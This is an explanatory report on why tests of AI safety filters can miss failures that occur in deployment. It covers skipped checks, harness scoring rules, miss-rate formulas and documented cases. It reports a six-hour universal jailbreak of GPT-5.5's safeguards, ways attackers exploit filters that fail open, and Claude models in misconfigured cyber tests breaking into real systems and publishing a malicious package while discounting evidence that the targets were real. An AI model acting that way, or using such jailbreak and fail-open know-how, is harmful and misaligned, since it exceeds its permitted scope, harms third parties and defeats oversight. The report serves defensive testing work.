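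|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 / 960 | 2.1% | The filter's accuracy when it finishes |
| Count them as blocked | 20 / 1,000 | 2.0% | A product that fails closed |
| Count them as passed | 60 / 1,000 | 6.0% | A product that fails open |

Leaving out the 40 unfinished checks is reasonable if the team wants to compare classifiers. But this application fails open, so 60 harmful prompts got past the filter, and only the 6.0% figure describes the protection its users get. The other two rules give almost the same number, so a team that tried only those two might wrongly conclude that unfinished checks don't matter.

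The choice of rule can also change which of two filters looks better. Suppose a second filter finishes every check and judges 30 of the 1,000 prompts to be safe. Its miss rate is 3.0% under every rule. If the harness leaves out timeouts, the second filter looks worse than the first, even though it lets through half as many harmful prompts.

If the harness instead reran the 40 checks until they all finished, the filter would probably catch about 39 of them, and the miss rate would again be 2.1%. If the harness kept no record of the first attempts, nobody could work out the 6.0% figure.

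The choice of denominator changed one system's score by about five percentage points in a biomedical benchmark. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent five AI systems 480 prompts that sought dangerous technical details. For one system, GPT-5.6 Sol, the provider's safeguards blocked 93 requests before the model answered, and 103 of the remaining 387 requests drew replies with detailed information. That is 21.5% of all requests, or 26.6% of those that got through. Zhu and colleagues use the lower figure as their main result because the safeguards are part of the system people use, but they also report the higher one. Counting the 93 requests as safe is right because the safeguards really blocked them. It would be wrong if they had failed because of brief outages, since an attacker could have sent them again a minute later.

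### What current harnesses record

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three possible outcomes for each test case in the Inspect harness. The scorer can give a verdict, raise an error or mark the case "unscored", and only verdicts count towards the score. In the guide's example, four cases end in a correct answer, an incorrect answer, an error and an unreadable reply from the grading model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two cases.

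By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, which is hard to overlook. Testers who use an unreliable service can set a tolerance, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives the example of allowing errors in up to 10% of cases. If the 40 timeouts in the invented run reached Inspect as errors, they would be 4% of the total, so with that tolerance the run would finish with a warning and Inspect would score the other 960. With the `score_on_error` option, Inspect also scores failed cases, using whatever the system had produced before the error.

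Repeating a test can hide scoring failures. Suppose Inspect runs a case twice, and the scorer marks it correct once and returns no verdict the other time. The default average for that case is 1.0, and the summary lists one scored case and no unscored ones. The summary can therefore show a perfect score for a case where scoring failed half the time, although the log keeps the individual results.

When Anthropic's classifiers block a case, Inspect still scores it instead of recording an error. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI warns is indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. Testers can use the `fail_on_refusal` option to turn the block into an error, but if the run tolerates errors, the blocked case drops out of the score. An empty reply may get the label "NOANSWER", which is also worth zero by default.

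*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark that runs on Stanford's HELM framework, instead gives a blocked request the full score of 1.0. When Google's filter blocked a request to a Gemini model, it returned an API error. The researchers recorded an empty reply and scored it as a refusal, without using the model that normally judges replies. The difference from Inspect makes sense, because AIR-Bench measures how often a system refuses risky requests, while many Inspect tests measure whether a model can do a task. But a harness has to apply the AIR-Bench rule only to errors that come from the filter, because otherwise a network outage would produce a perfect safety score.

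Google makes blocked prompts recognisable. According to Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*, the response to a blocked prompt has a filled-in `promptFeedback` field and no `candidates` field, which normally holds the model's replies. If a harness looks only for a reply, its programmer has to decide whether a missing reply means a crash, an empty answer or a block.

The scanner garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, excludes outputs it can't score from the total. garak's *Reporting* calls these outputs "nones". If every output in a category is unusable, the report shows 0/0 and the number of nones instead of a percentage, so the result can't be mistaken for a perfect score. If only some are unusable, the report still shows an ordinary percentage. With 40 nones among 1,000 outputs, for example, garak would calculate the score from the other 960, and a reader would have to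 look up the number of nones to notice.

How Promptfoo scores a skipped check depends on which test the developer writes. Its `not-guardrails` test passes if the filter flags the prompt, and its `guardrails` test passes if the filter doesn't. A skipped check produces no flag, so a `not-guardrails` test of an attack fails and the developer sees a miss. A `guardrails` test of a harmless prompt passes, just as it would if the filter had cleared the prompt. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* still warned on 28 November 2026 that a normal reply doesn't prove that screening ran, because Google's platform can skip Model Armor and continue.

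The same version of the guide also confirms that promptfoo records a flag when Model Armor blocks a prompt, but a general provider error when it blocks a model's reply. The error never reaches the `guardrails` test, so an output filter that worked perfectly would appear as a series of errors, and a tester who excluded errors would discard every successful block. Promptfoo advises developers to test replies by calling Model Armor's screening interface directly. That interface reports whether each filter ran, and the guide classes partial, failed or skipped screening as "indeterminate" instead of clean. However, a direct call doesn't test how Google's platform reacts when Model Armor is unavailable.

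The general benchmark harness lmms-eval could crash when a model used up its token allowance on reasoning and never answered. The crash discarded the whole run, even if 99 of 100 cases had succeeded. dankit (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed replacing the missing reply with an empty string so that the run could finish and users could see what had gone wrong. This is sensible for a test of ability, where an empty answer is normally wrong and lowers the score, but it can raise the score on a safety test because an empty reply contains nothing harmful.

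### Why scoring mistakes often make a system look safer

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes ten defects in a safety evaluation. Six made the system look safer than it was, only one overstated how often attacks worked, and the other three affected a different measurement. In one case, the evaluation recorded a refusal when the model had merely repeated its prompt. The paper points out that a broken safety evaluation will by default report that no attack succeeded, and that nobody looks for a bug after a result like that.

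The error can be large. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The researchers withdrew an earlier draft's claim that Claude refused 42% of the time, because they had misclassified calls that failed when Anthropic's servers were short of capacity as refusals. In the corrected results, no model kept refusing after the test program told it once more that the work was authorised. The paper recommends that logs record the category of every API error, so that researchers don't mistake an overloaded server for a safety measure.

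Researchers also disagree about how to classify empty and blocked outputs:

- *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counted three empty replies as safe refusals. Its separate refusal rate depends on keywords, which an empty reply doesn't contain, so the same reply is a refusal in one statistic and not in the other.
- In *Harm or Humor* (2026), models had to identify harmful jokes, and the researchers recorded blocked or empty outputs as "harmful". They wanted to avoid improving a model's score by dropping difficult items. However, this rule gives the model credit for a correct answer whenever the joke really was harmful. It affected well under 1% of the items.
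- *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records an Azure filter block as a refusal but adds a separate field showing that the provider's filter was responsible.

The last method is the safest because anyone can recalculate the result under a different rule.

A score can also credit the filter with refusals that came from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent harmful requests to a model as pictures of text. The system refused 100 of 100 requests with a filter that could read images, and 91 of 100 with a text-only filter. The image-reading filter blocked 99 requests itself, but the text-only filter blocked none because the harness never passed it the pictures, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

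The researchers separated the two kinds of refusal by searching for the exact message the filter returns when it blocks something. The same search would expose a filter that crashed on every request while the model kept refusing. It would miss some faults, because Zhang and colleagues automatically counted empty replies as refusals. They did this to allow for blocks by the API provider, but an outage that returned empty replies would also be counted as a refusal.

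### From skipped checks to the deployed miss rate

A team that knows how often its filter skips a check can estimate how much harmful content gets past it in deployment. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests that go unchecked, and *c* the catch rate on the requests that the filter does check. If the product fails open, all of the unchecked share gets through. The filter checks the remaining 1 − *u* and misses 1 − *c* of them, so

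miss rate if the product fails open = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)

In the 1,000-prompt example, *u* is 4% and *c* is 940/960, or 97.9%. The formula gives 4% + (96% × 2.1%), which is 6.0%, the same as counting the 60 prompts directly.

The formula can also be written as (1 − *c*) + *uc*. The first part is the filter's own miss rate. The second is the share of requests that the filter would have caught but never checked, and it makes the most difference when the filter is very accurate:

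| Harmful requests left unchecked (*u*) | Miss rate at *c* = 90% | At *c* = 99% | At *c* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The last row uses the timeout rate of the busy service in the earlier example. With a catch rate of 99.9%, leaving 0.5% of harmful requests unchecked raises the miss rate from 0.1% to about 0.6%, six times as high. The same failures barely change the miss rate when the catch rate is 90%.

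A team with a weak filter should usually improve the classifier first. A team with a 99.9% catch rate and 0.5% of requests unchecked would gain little from that, since even a perfect classifier would only reduce the miss rate from 0.6% to 0.5%. Halving the skipped checks would reduce the miss rate to about 0.35%.

If the product fails closed, the unchecked requests don't get through:

miss rate if the product fails closed = (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)

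With the same 99.9% catch rate and 0.5% of checks failing, the miss rate is just under 0.1%. The cost is that the product also refuses harmless requests whose checks fail. If *v* is the share of harmless requests whose checks fail and *f* is the filter's false alarm rate, then

harmless requests refused = *v* + (1 − *v*)*f*

With *v* at 0.5% and *f* at 0.1%, the product refuses about 0.6% of harmless requests, or about 6,000 per million, compared with 1,000 if every check finished.

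These formulas describe how many harmful requests get past the filter, not how many harmful answers users receive. If the model refused nine out of ten of those requests, a miss rate of 0.6% would lead to harmful answers in 0.06% of cases. The model may refuse skipped requests more often than missed ones, since a request that fools a filter is more likely to be well disguised.

### Harmful requests may go unchecked more often

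A company can measure the share of all its traffic that goes unchecked, but the formula uses the share of harmful requests that go unchecked, which can be very different. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Checks fail for 0.1% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones, which makes 999 and 50 failures. The company sees 1,049 failures, or about 0.1% of all requests. If it used that figure as *u*, with a catch rate of 99.9%, it would estimate a miss rate of 0.2%, when the real rate would be 5.1%.

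Checks may fail more often on harmful requests, which can need more processing. In the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, for example, only exchanges flagged by the first classifier go on to the second. If both stages had to finish within one time limit, harmful requests would be more likely to exceed it. Attackers may also disguise a request in a long prompt, which takes longer to check. For an attacker who knows how to make the filter fail, *u* is close to 100%.

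Direct measurements of this seem to be lacking, but similar failures in AI graders cluster around harmful content. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that used Gemini to rate videos. Google's safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the inputs from being scored. Among videos found through searches, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity and body exposure, but zero or nearly zero for gambling, drugs and dangerous challenges. The audit therefore underestimated the categories that were most important to measure. The breakdown by category is based on only 23 blocks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

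*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with using models to judge other models' replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to grade about 27% of one model's replies to a set of harmful prompts. Kaiyom and colleagues had picked this combination of model and prompts because it caused the most failures. Most of the failures were refusals to grade, and they occurred mainly where the replies were more harmful. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges instead, and these graded all or nearly all of the same replies. If they had kept Claude and left out the ungraded replies, the worst models would probably have got better scores.

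Retries can introduce a related bias. UK AISI warns that if errors occur mainly with certain inputs, retrying those cases gives them more chances to succeed than others. It recommends checking whether the retried cases have different results from the rest. A team testing a filter can similarly count unfinished checks separately for harmful and harmless messages, which takes almost no extra work because the messages are already labeled.

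An attacker can exploit even random failures by trying again. If 0.5% of checks fail independently, someone who sends the same request 200 times has a 63% chance that at least one attempt goes unchecked. garak reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an attack works on one of five replies, the ordinary success rate is 20%, but the attacker has succeeded within five attempts.

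### What a run without any skips can show

Suppose a team runs its test and the filter finishes every check. The skip rate might be zero, or it might be so low that the team didn't happen to see a skip. If the true rate is *p* and requests are independent, the chance of seeing no skips in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

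(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is why it is called the rule of three.

| Requests without a skip | 95% upper bound on the skip rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is slightly too high for such a small sample. OpenAI's Guardrails evaluation tool takes 25 timing samples by default when it compares models. That may be enough to estimate a typical response time, but it can't show that timeouts are rare.

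A run of 1,000 requests is also small for an accurate filter. With a catch rate of 99.9%, a skip rate of 0.1% would double the miss rate to 0.2%, but the team would have a 37% chance of seeing no skips in the run. The team needs 30,000 requests without a skip to rule out a skip rate above 0.01%. One skip in those 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.016%.

Bootstrapping, which garak uses for its confidence intervals, doesn't solve this problem. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the observed results. If the original run contains no skips, none of the new samples will either, so a plain bootstrap would give a range from 0% to 0%.

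The rule also assumes that requests are independent, which is doubtful for software failures. Suppose a filter is unavailable for one hour each month and works perfectly the rest of the time. Its average skip rate is about 0.14%, but a team that sends 30,000 requests in ten minutes will almost certainly miss the outage. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.01%, about a fourteenth of the true average. Spreading the requests over several weeks would give better evidence than sending more at once.

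A larger sample doesn't help if the harness can't produce or record a skip. A mock that always answers immediately has a skip rate of zero by design. After a million requests to it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, but that bound applies only to the mock. A larger sample also doesn't help if the harness waits 30 seconds when the product waits one, or if it records every timeout as a refusal, which keeps the count of skips at zero even if the filter skips checks during the test.

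A speed test on an idle server has a milder version of this limitation. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, testers timed 450 requests per model, one at a time, after discarding 20 warm-up requests. This is a fair way to compare the models' speed, but even if all 450 requests had finished within a product's time limit, the resulting bound of about 0.7% would apply only to a warmed-up server with no other traffic.

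## Which cases have been documented in AI systems?

Companies have published few cases in which a test of an AI system ran under conditions that differed from the product's. The clearest one involving a safety filter dates from April 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the safeguards around OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### GPT-5.5: a fix that the tester couldn't verify

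GPT-5.5 was better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI strengthened the filter that limits what users can do with those skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage design similar to Anthropic's. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI allows verified professionals to do some advanced security work that the filter blocks for the general public.

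UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single way around the safeguards that works on many forbidden requests. It drew prohibited answers to every malicious request that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to OpenAI, UK AISI could not test whether the final version worked because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

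Other accounts differ on where the fault was. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the institute's statement that a configuration issue kept it from verifying the final version. The Decoder, a technology news site, places the issue in the "deployed version". If only the institute's copy had the fault, users may have had a working filter, and only the independent evidence was missing. The public was using a misconfigured product if the fault was in the deployed version.

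OpenAI's wording fits the first reading better. OpenAI supplied the version, so it should know what was wrong with it, though it has an interest in how readers understand the fault. None of these accounts identifies the setting or shows whether the filter blocked too little, blocked too much or didn't run. It is also unclear whether the institute later verified the final configuration.

OpenAI ran separate campaigns with outside experts and reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from them. That is evidence about the right configuration, but OpenAI's statement covers only the attacks from those campaigns and doesn't mention the one UK AISI found. Repeating known attacks also can't show how long an expert would need to find a new one, and UK AISI had shown that six hours was enough for the earlier version. OpenAI could therefore say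 that it had changed its safeguards, but it couldn't say that UK AISI had confirmed the result, and it didn't claim that.

For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the kind of before-and-after comparison that was missing here. It used automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. The attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, 10.0% with the safeguards running, and 0% after further changes. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the 0% applies to a single attack.

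OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations a special connection to GPT-5.6 that it said "mirrors product behavior". UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### A measured gap between replayed and live conversations

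OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 also contains direct evidence that a test can give different results from live use. Before release, OpenAI took conversations between people and an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new last reply to each. Software then labelled the new replies for policy violations. From these labels, OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy.

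OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own replies. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in live use, so the violation rates should have been about the same, but they differed. OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. It mentions that traffic and its processing software change over time, and that the full context of a live conversation is hard to reconstruct.

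The estimates exclude the filter by design, so OpenAI expects the rate of violations that reach users to be lower. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal a fault in any filter. But a filter test built from replayed conversations would have to reconstruct the same context, and the replay might lose details that the filter needs.

### Silent failures in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a much smaller system in far more detail. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that connects several language models to WhatsApp and Discord. It has been in continuous use since March 2026 and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something had gone wrong while all the automated indicators looked normal. Wu afterwards traced the full chain of causes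 for each incident.

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice:

| What hid the failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | An older command shell disabled a monitoring program's alarm |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places |
| Software swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert read only "502: Bad Gateway" when a usage quota had run out |
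| A language model turned the error into a believable story | 4 | Error messages became an "analysis" of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

One of the wrong assumptions left a component running without its filter for five days. The component needed a registry file and looked for it in three places, but the deployment software had put it somewhere else. The component then switched to an unfiltered mode and recorded this in a log that nobody read. Its unit tests ran the same code as live use, with only the file's location different. They passed the whole time because the developers had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption.

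Wu doesn't call this component a safety filter or say what got through. But a safety filter that loads its rules from a file could fail the same way if its developers wrote a similar fallback. Libraries that continue after a crash by default already behave much like this.

In a later incident, the tests used documents with a style of heading that the live program never produces. All 12 tests passed, while in live use the assistant sent three message windows instead of four. This did little harm, but the same mistake could cause a filter that splits long documents at their headings to lose part of a text, and its tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

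Another incident involved checks that failed open. An automatic tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import that the line needed. Each script raised an exception when it reached the line. A guard caught the exception and skipped the new validation step, as it was designed to do when errors occurred. The step never ran in any of the scripts, although every test and syntax check passed.

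The software that audited the assistant had similar faults. Its summary counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it reported that every rule held even when some checks weren't working. A test harness that drops errors from its score has the same fault. In addition, 67 checks, about 8% of the 827 in the system by the end of the study, ran empty code for months because the audit program looked for their instructions in the wrong field of a configuration file. Empty code raises no errors, so all 67 passed. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and finding that the check still passed.

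The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system denied a backup program access to an external disk. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The assistant's monitoring now records a denial separately from an empty result.

A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, for example because a daily analysis hadn't arrived. The 4,286 unit tests found almost none, but Wu points out that this is partly because the study covered only silent incidents, which excludes faults that tests caught early. The study therefore can't show how many faults the tests prevented. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the audit, as it stood beforehand, couldn't have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly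 block a repeat of 13.

These numbers describe one system on one type of computer over eight weeks. Wu and Anthropic's AI assistant Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Readers can check many of the figures because Wu has published the code and all 22 reports. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply to other systems. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and it probably wouldn't apply to safety filters, whose failures are harder for users to notice. The data leave out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, so the longest failures may have lasted well over 60 days.

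### A public contest with a faulty interface

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer in harmful detail, and an automated grader judged the answers.

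On the first day, VentureBeat reported a bug in the website's interface that let participants move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. A participant's level was therefore no longer reliable evidence of what the model had revealed, and anyone who judged the filter by those levels would have underestimated it. Mistakes in safety evaluations more often lead people to overestimate the safeguards being tested.

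VentureBeat doesn't report how many people used the bug or when Anthropic fixed it. The bug didn't put Anthropic's customers at risk, because the company hadn't yet added the classifiers to its products.

The grader, a Claude model, had a separate fault that could make the filter look stronger than it was. According to Anthropic, it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Most participants who had this problem ran the grader again. Anthropic itself regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

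Four participants passed all eight levels. Anthropic examined their methods and judged one to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Its main conclusion therefore doesn't depend only on the website's count of levels passed or on the automated grader.

Anthropic also made two choices that set the contest apart from real use and made the filter easier to beat. A grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a product it could have updated them after an attack. These choices also made the contest more informative, because everyone was attacking the same filter.

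Grading also caused problems in an earlier private contest, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Many of them won points by exploiting the grading rules, for instance by getting the prototype to give very long answers that were likely to contain something that matched the grading criteria. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as concluding that attackers target a system's weakest component, which here "appeared to be the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves".

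### Faults in Anthropic's live service

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models and published a postmortem describing them. The published accounts don't connect the faults with safety filters.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists them:

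- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that these requests went to the wrong servers.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the text that three models produced, for between four and nine days. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next word. It lasted almost two weeks.

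Anthropic runs Claude on hardware from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and has strict standards to ensure the models behave the same on all three. All three faults arose in the live service, one in the routing, one in the settings of particular servers, and one in the compiler for Google's chips. Testing a model on a correctly configured server would have missed the first two.

Even tests of the live service might have missed the faults. If each request in the worst hour had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 20 test requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that was misrouted. But the tester would have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual, which is hard when answers vary anyway. The three faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to The Decoder,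 Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of updates for customers, shows that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them in more places. The software developer Mike Hearn argued on the forum Hacker News that the faults pointed to a lack of unit tests, and that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its output instead of passing or failing. Better evaluations and more unit tests would probably both help, although unit tests, which can easily catch a known compiler bug, can't detect that live requests are going to the wrong server.

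Many safety filters are also models that run on servers, so a similar fault could lower a filter's catch rate without causing an error or a timeout. It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's classifiers ran on the affected servers.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had left machines in some of its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the exercises, had known about the connection.

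While looking for the hidden text, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual classifiers to measure what the models could do, so no filter was being tested and none failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at UK AISI, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

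The misconfiguration went unnoticed for about six months. The first known incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic writes that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

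Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic said both times that the test setup was wrong.

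In the same follow-up, Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the attacks. The cybersecurity classifiers of a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. One monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. These results cover the safeguards' verdicts but not whether those verdicts would have been enforced.

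### How common are such faults?

There seems to be no count or survey of differences between filter tests and deployed filters, and the public cases are too few and too varied to substitute for one. The GPT-5.5 case is the only one of them in which a configuration fault interfered with testing a filter for a product that was about to launch, and the public doesn't know what the fault was.

To estimate how common such faults are, researchers would need to know how many deployed filters have been checked for differences from their test results, including those where the check found no fault. Companies don't publish that number. The public record could look the same whether one filter in ten had a serious fault and companies disclosed almost none of the faults, or one in 10,000 did and companies disclosed nearly all of them.

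Most of these cases also became public for reasons that had little to do with routine checks. Users complained about Claude's answers, contest participants found the interface bug, and Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests after another company reported an incident. Faults that users can't see, in systems that nobody has a reason to investigate, are much less likely to be discovered.

Even Anthropic's search doesn't show how often tests run with the wrong network settings. In its first review, six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, led to break-ins on real systems. That count would leave out any misconfigured run in which Claude never left the exercise.

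## How can a test exercise the path that users get?

Most of the documented faults were found by accident. A team can look for them deliberately by running its tests on the path that users' requests take, or by breaking that path. It needs to do both, because tests of the live service cover an outage only if one happens during the test, and simulating an outage doesn't show whether the live service is working.

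### Test what ships, and record what it was

Developers usually release software as a build, a package of code that they copy to their servers. The team should test that same build with the production configuration, not a separate test version. Before the harness sends any messages, it reads the build number, the settings, and the names and versions of the filter models from the running application. If any of these differ from the planned release, the harness stops. Otherwise, it stores them with the score. The settings should include thresholds, time limits, retries, the region, and what the application does after a failed check.

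This comparison finds forgotten thresholds, disabled checks and test-only time limits. Ctests do something similar by running existing tests with production configuration values. Neither method detects changes a provider makes without changing the model name.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a test report needs to record the version and safeguards tested as well as the model's name. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. On one set of harmful biology requests, the versions with full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the biology classifiers turned off refused only 2.1%, though OpenAI later supplied an update that refused them all without the classifiers.

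Experienced testers also make mistakes in settings. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Stop the run when a check fails

A harness that uses the product's settings also suppresses the same errors as the product. Turning on a strict option such as `raise_guardrail_errors` would expose them, but the test would then run different error-handling code from the product. The team can instead leave the option off and have the harness read the `execution_failed` field of every result. If a check has failed to execute, the harness stops the run or marks it as invalid. This detects suppressed errors, except in checks that hide their own errors.

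Stopping the harness at a failure makes sense when the team is measuring the catch rate. If the team wants to know how the product handles failures, the harness should continue and count them.

The team should also confirm that its tests can fail. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) removed key safety constraints from an application that sorts customer-support tickets. The share of replies that complied with the policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the harness blocked both versions from release.

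### Contract tests

For the filter behind `may_show`, one of the contract tests that Trenk and Bly recommend could look like this:

```python
def check_contract(service):
    response = service.check(KNOWN_VIOLENT_TEXT)
    assert response.status == 200
    assert response.body["violence"]["filtered"] is True
```

The team runs `check_contract(stub)` after every code change and `check_contract(real_service)` every night. If only the second test fails, for example because the vendor has renamed a field, the stub is out of date. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists this kind of change among its production faults, under the name "schema drift".

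Contract tests detect skew from outdated mocks but rarely find faults in error handling.

### Fault injection

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. In fault injection, testers cause these failures on purpose and observe the effects. When engineers do this in a live system, they call it chaos engineering.

To test the path that users get, the team puts a small program between the application and the filtering service. The program normally passes everything through. For chosen requests, it returns an error, cuts the answer short or delays it, and the test harness records what the user would have received. The program should sit on the network connection, because replacing a function inside the application may also remove the retries, time limits and error handling that the team wants to test.

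This method finds suppressed errors, badly chosen time limits and code that misreads unusual answers. It shows what happens when a check fails, but not how often checks fail.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws faults at random in fixed proportions: timeouts (30%), server errors (25%), rate limits (20%), network failures (15%), incomplete responses (5%), unreadable responses (3%) and empty responses (2%). That suits a study of average reliability, but a filter team should try every fault, because attackers can exploit a filter that fails open on just one. In 100 random draws, there is a 13% chance that an empty response never comes up. The team should also test the error object inside a successful response that `may_show` misread, since none of the seven faults exactly matches it.

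A fault-free test can miss a large drop in an AI agent's performance when its tools fail. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) ran 1,350 trials, some with faults in the agents' tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. This was a harsh test because most of the faults were permanent. The larger of the two models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one.

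*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records real tools' responses and replays them with 12 types of fault. A developer can apply a fix and repeat the same fault to see if the fix helps. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When the agents failed, they usually used wrong data confidently instead of crashing.

Some faults do serious damage only under load. In a stress test by Pandey and Singh, a provider returned a brief error and 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval. Together they hit the provider's rate limit on every retry, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

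None of these experiments tested a safety filter, but they fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that simple tests of error-handling code could have revealed the faults behind many catastrophic failures.

### A scripted provider for Java applications

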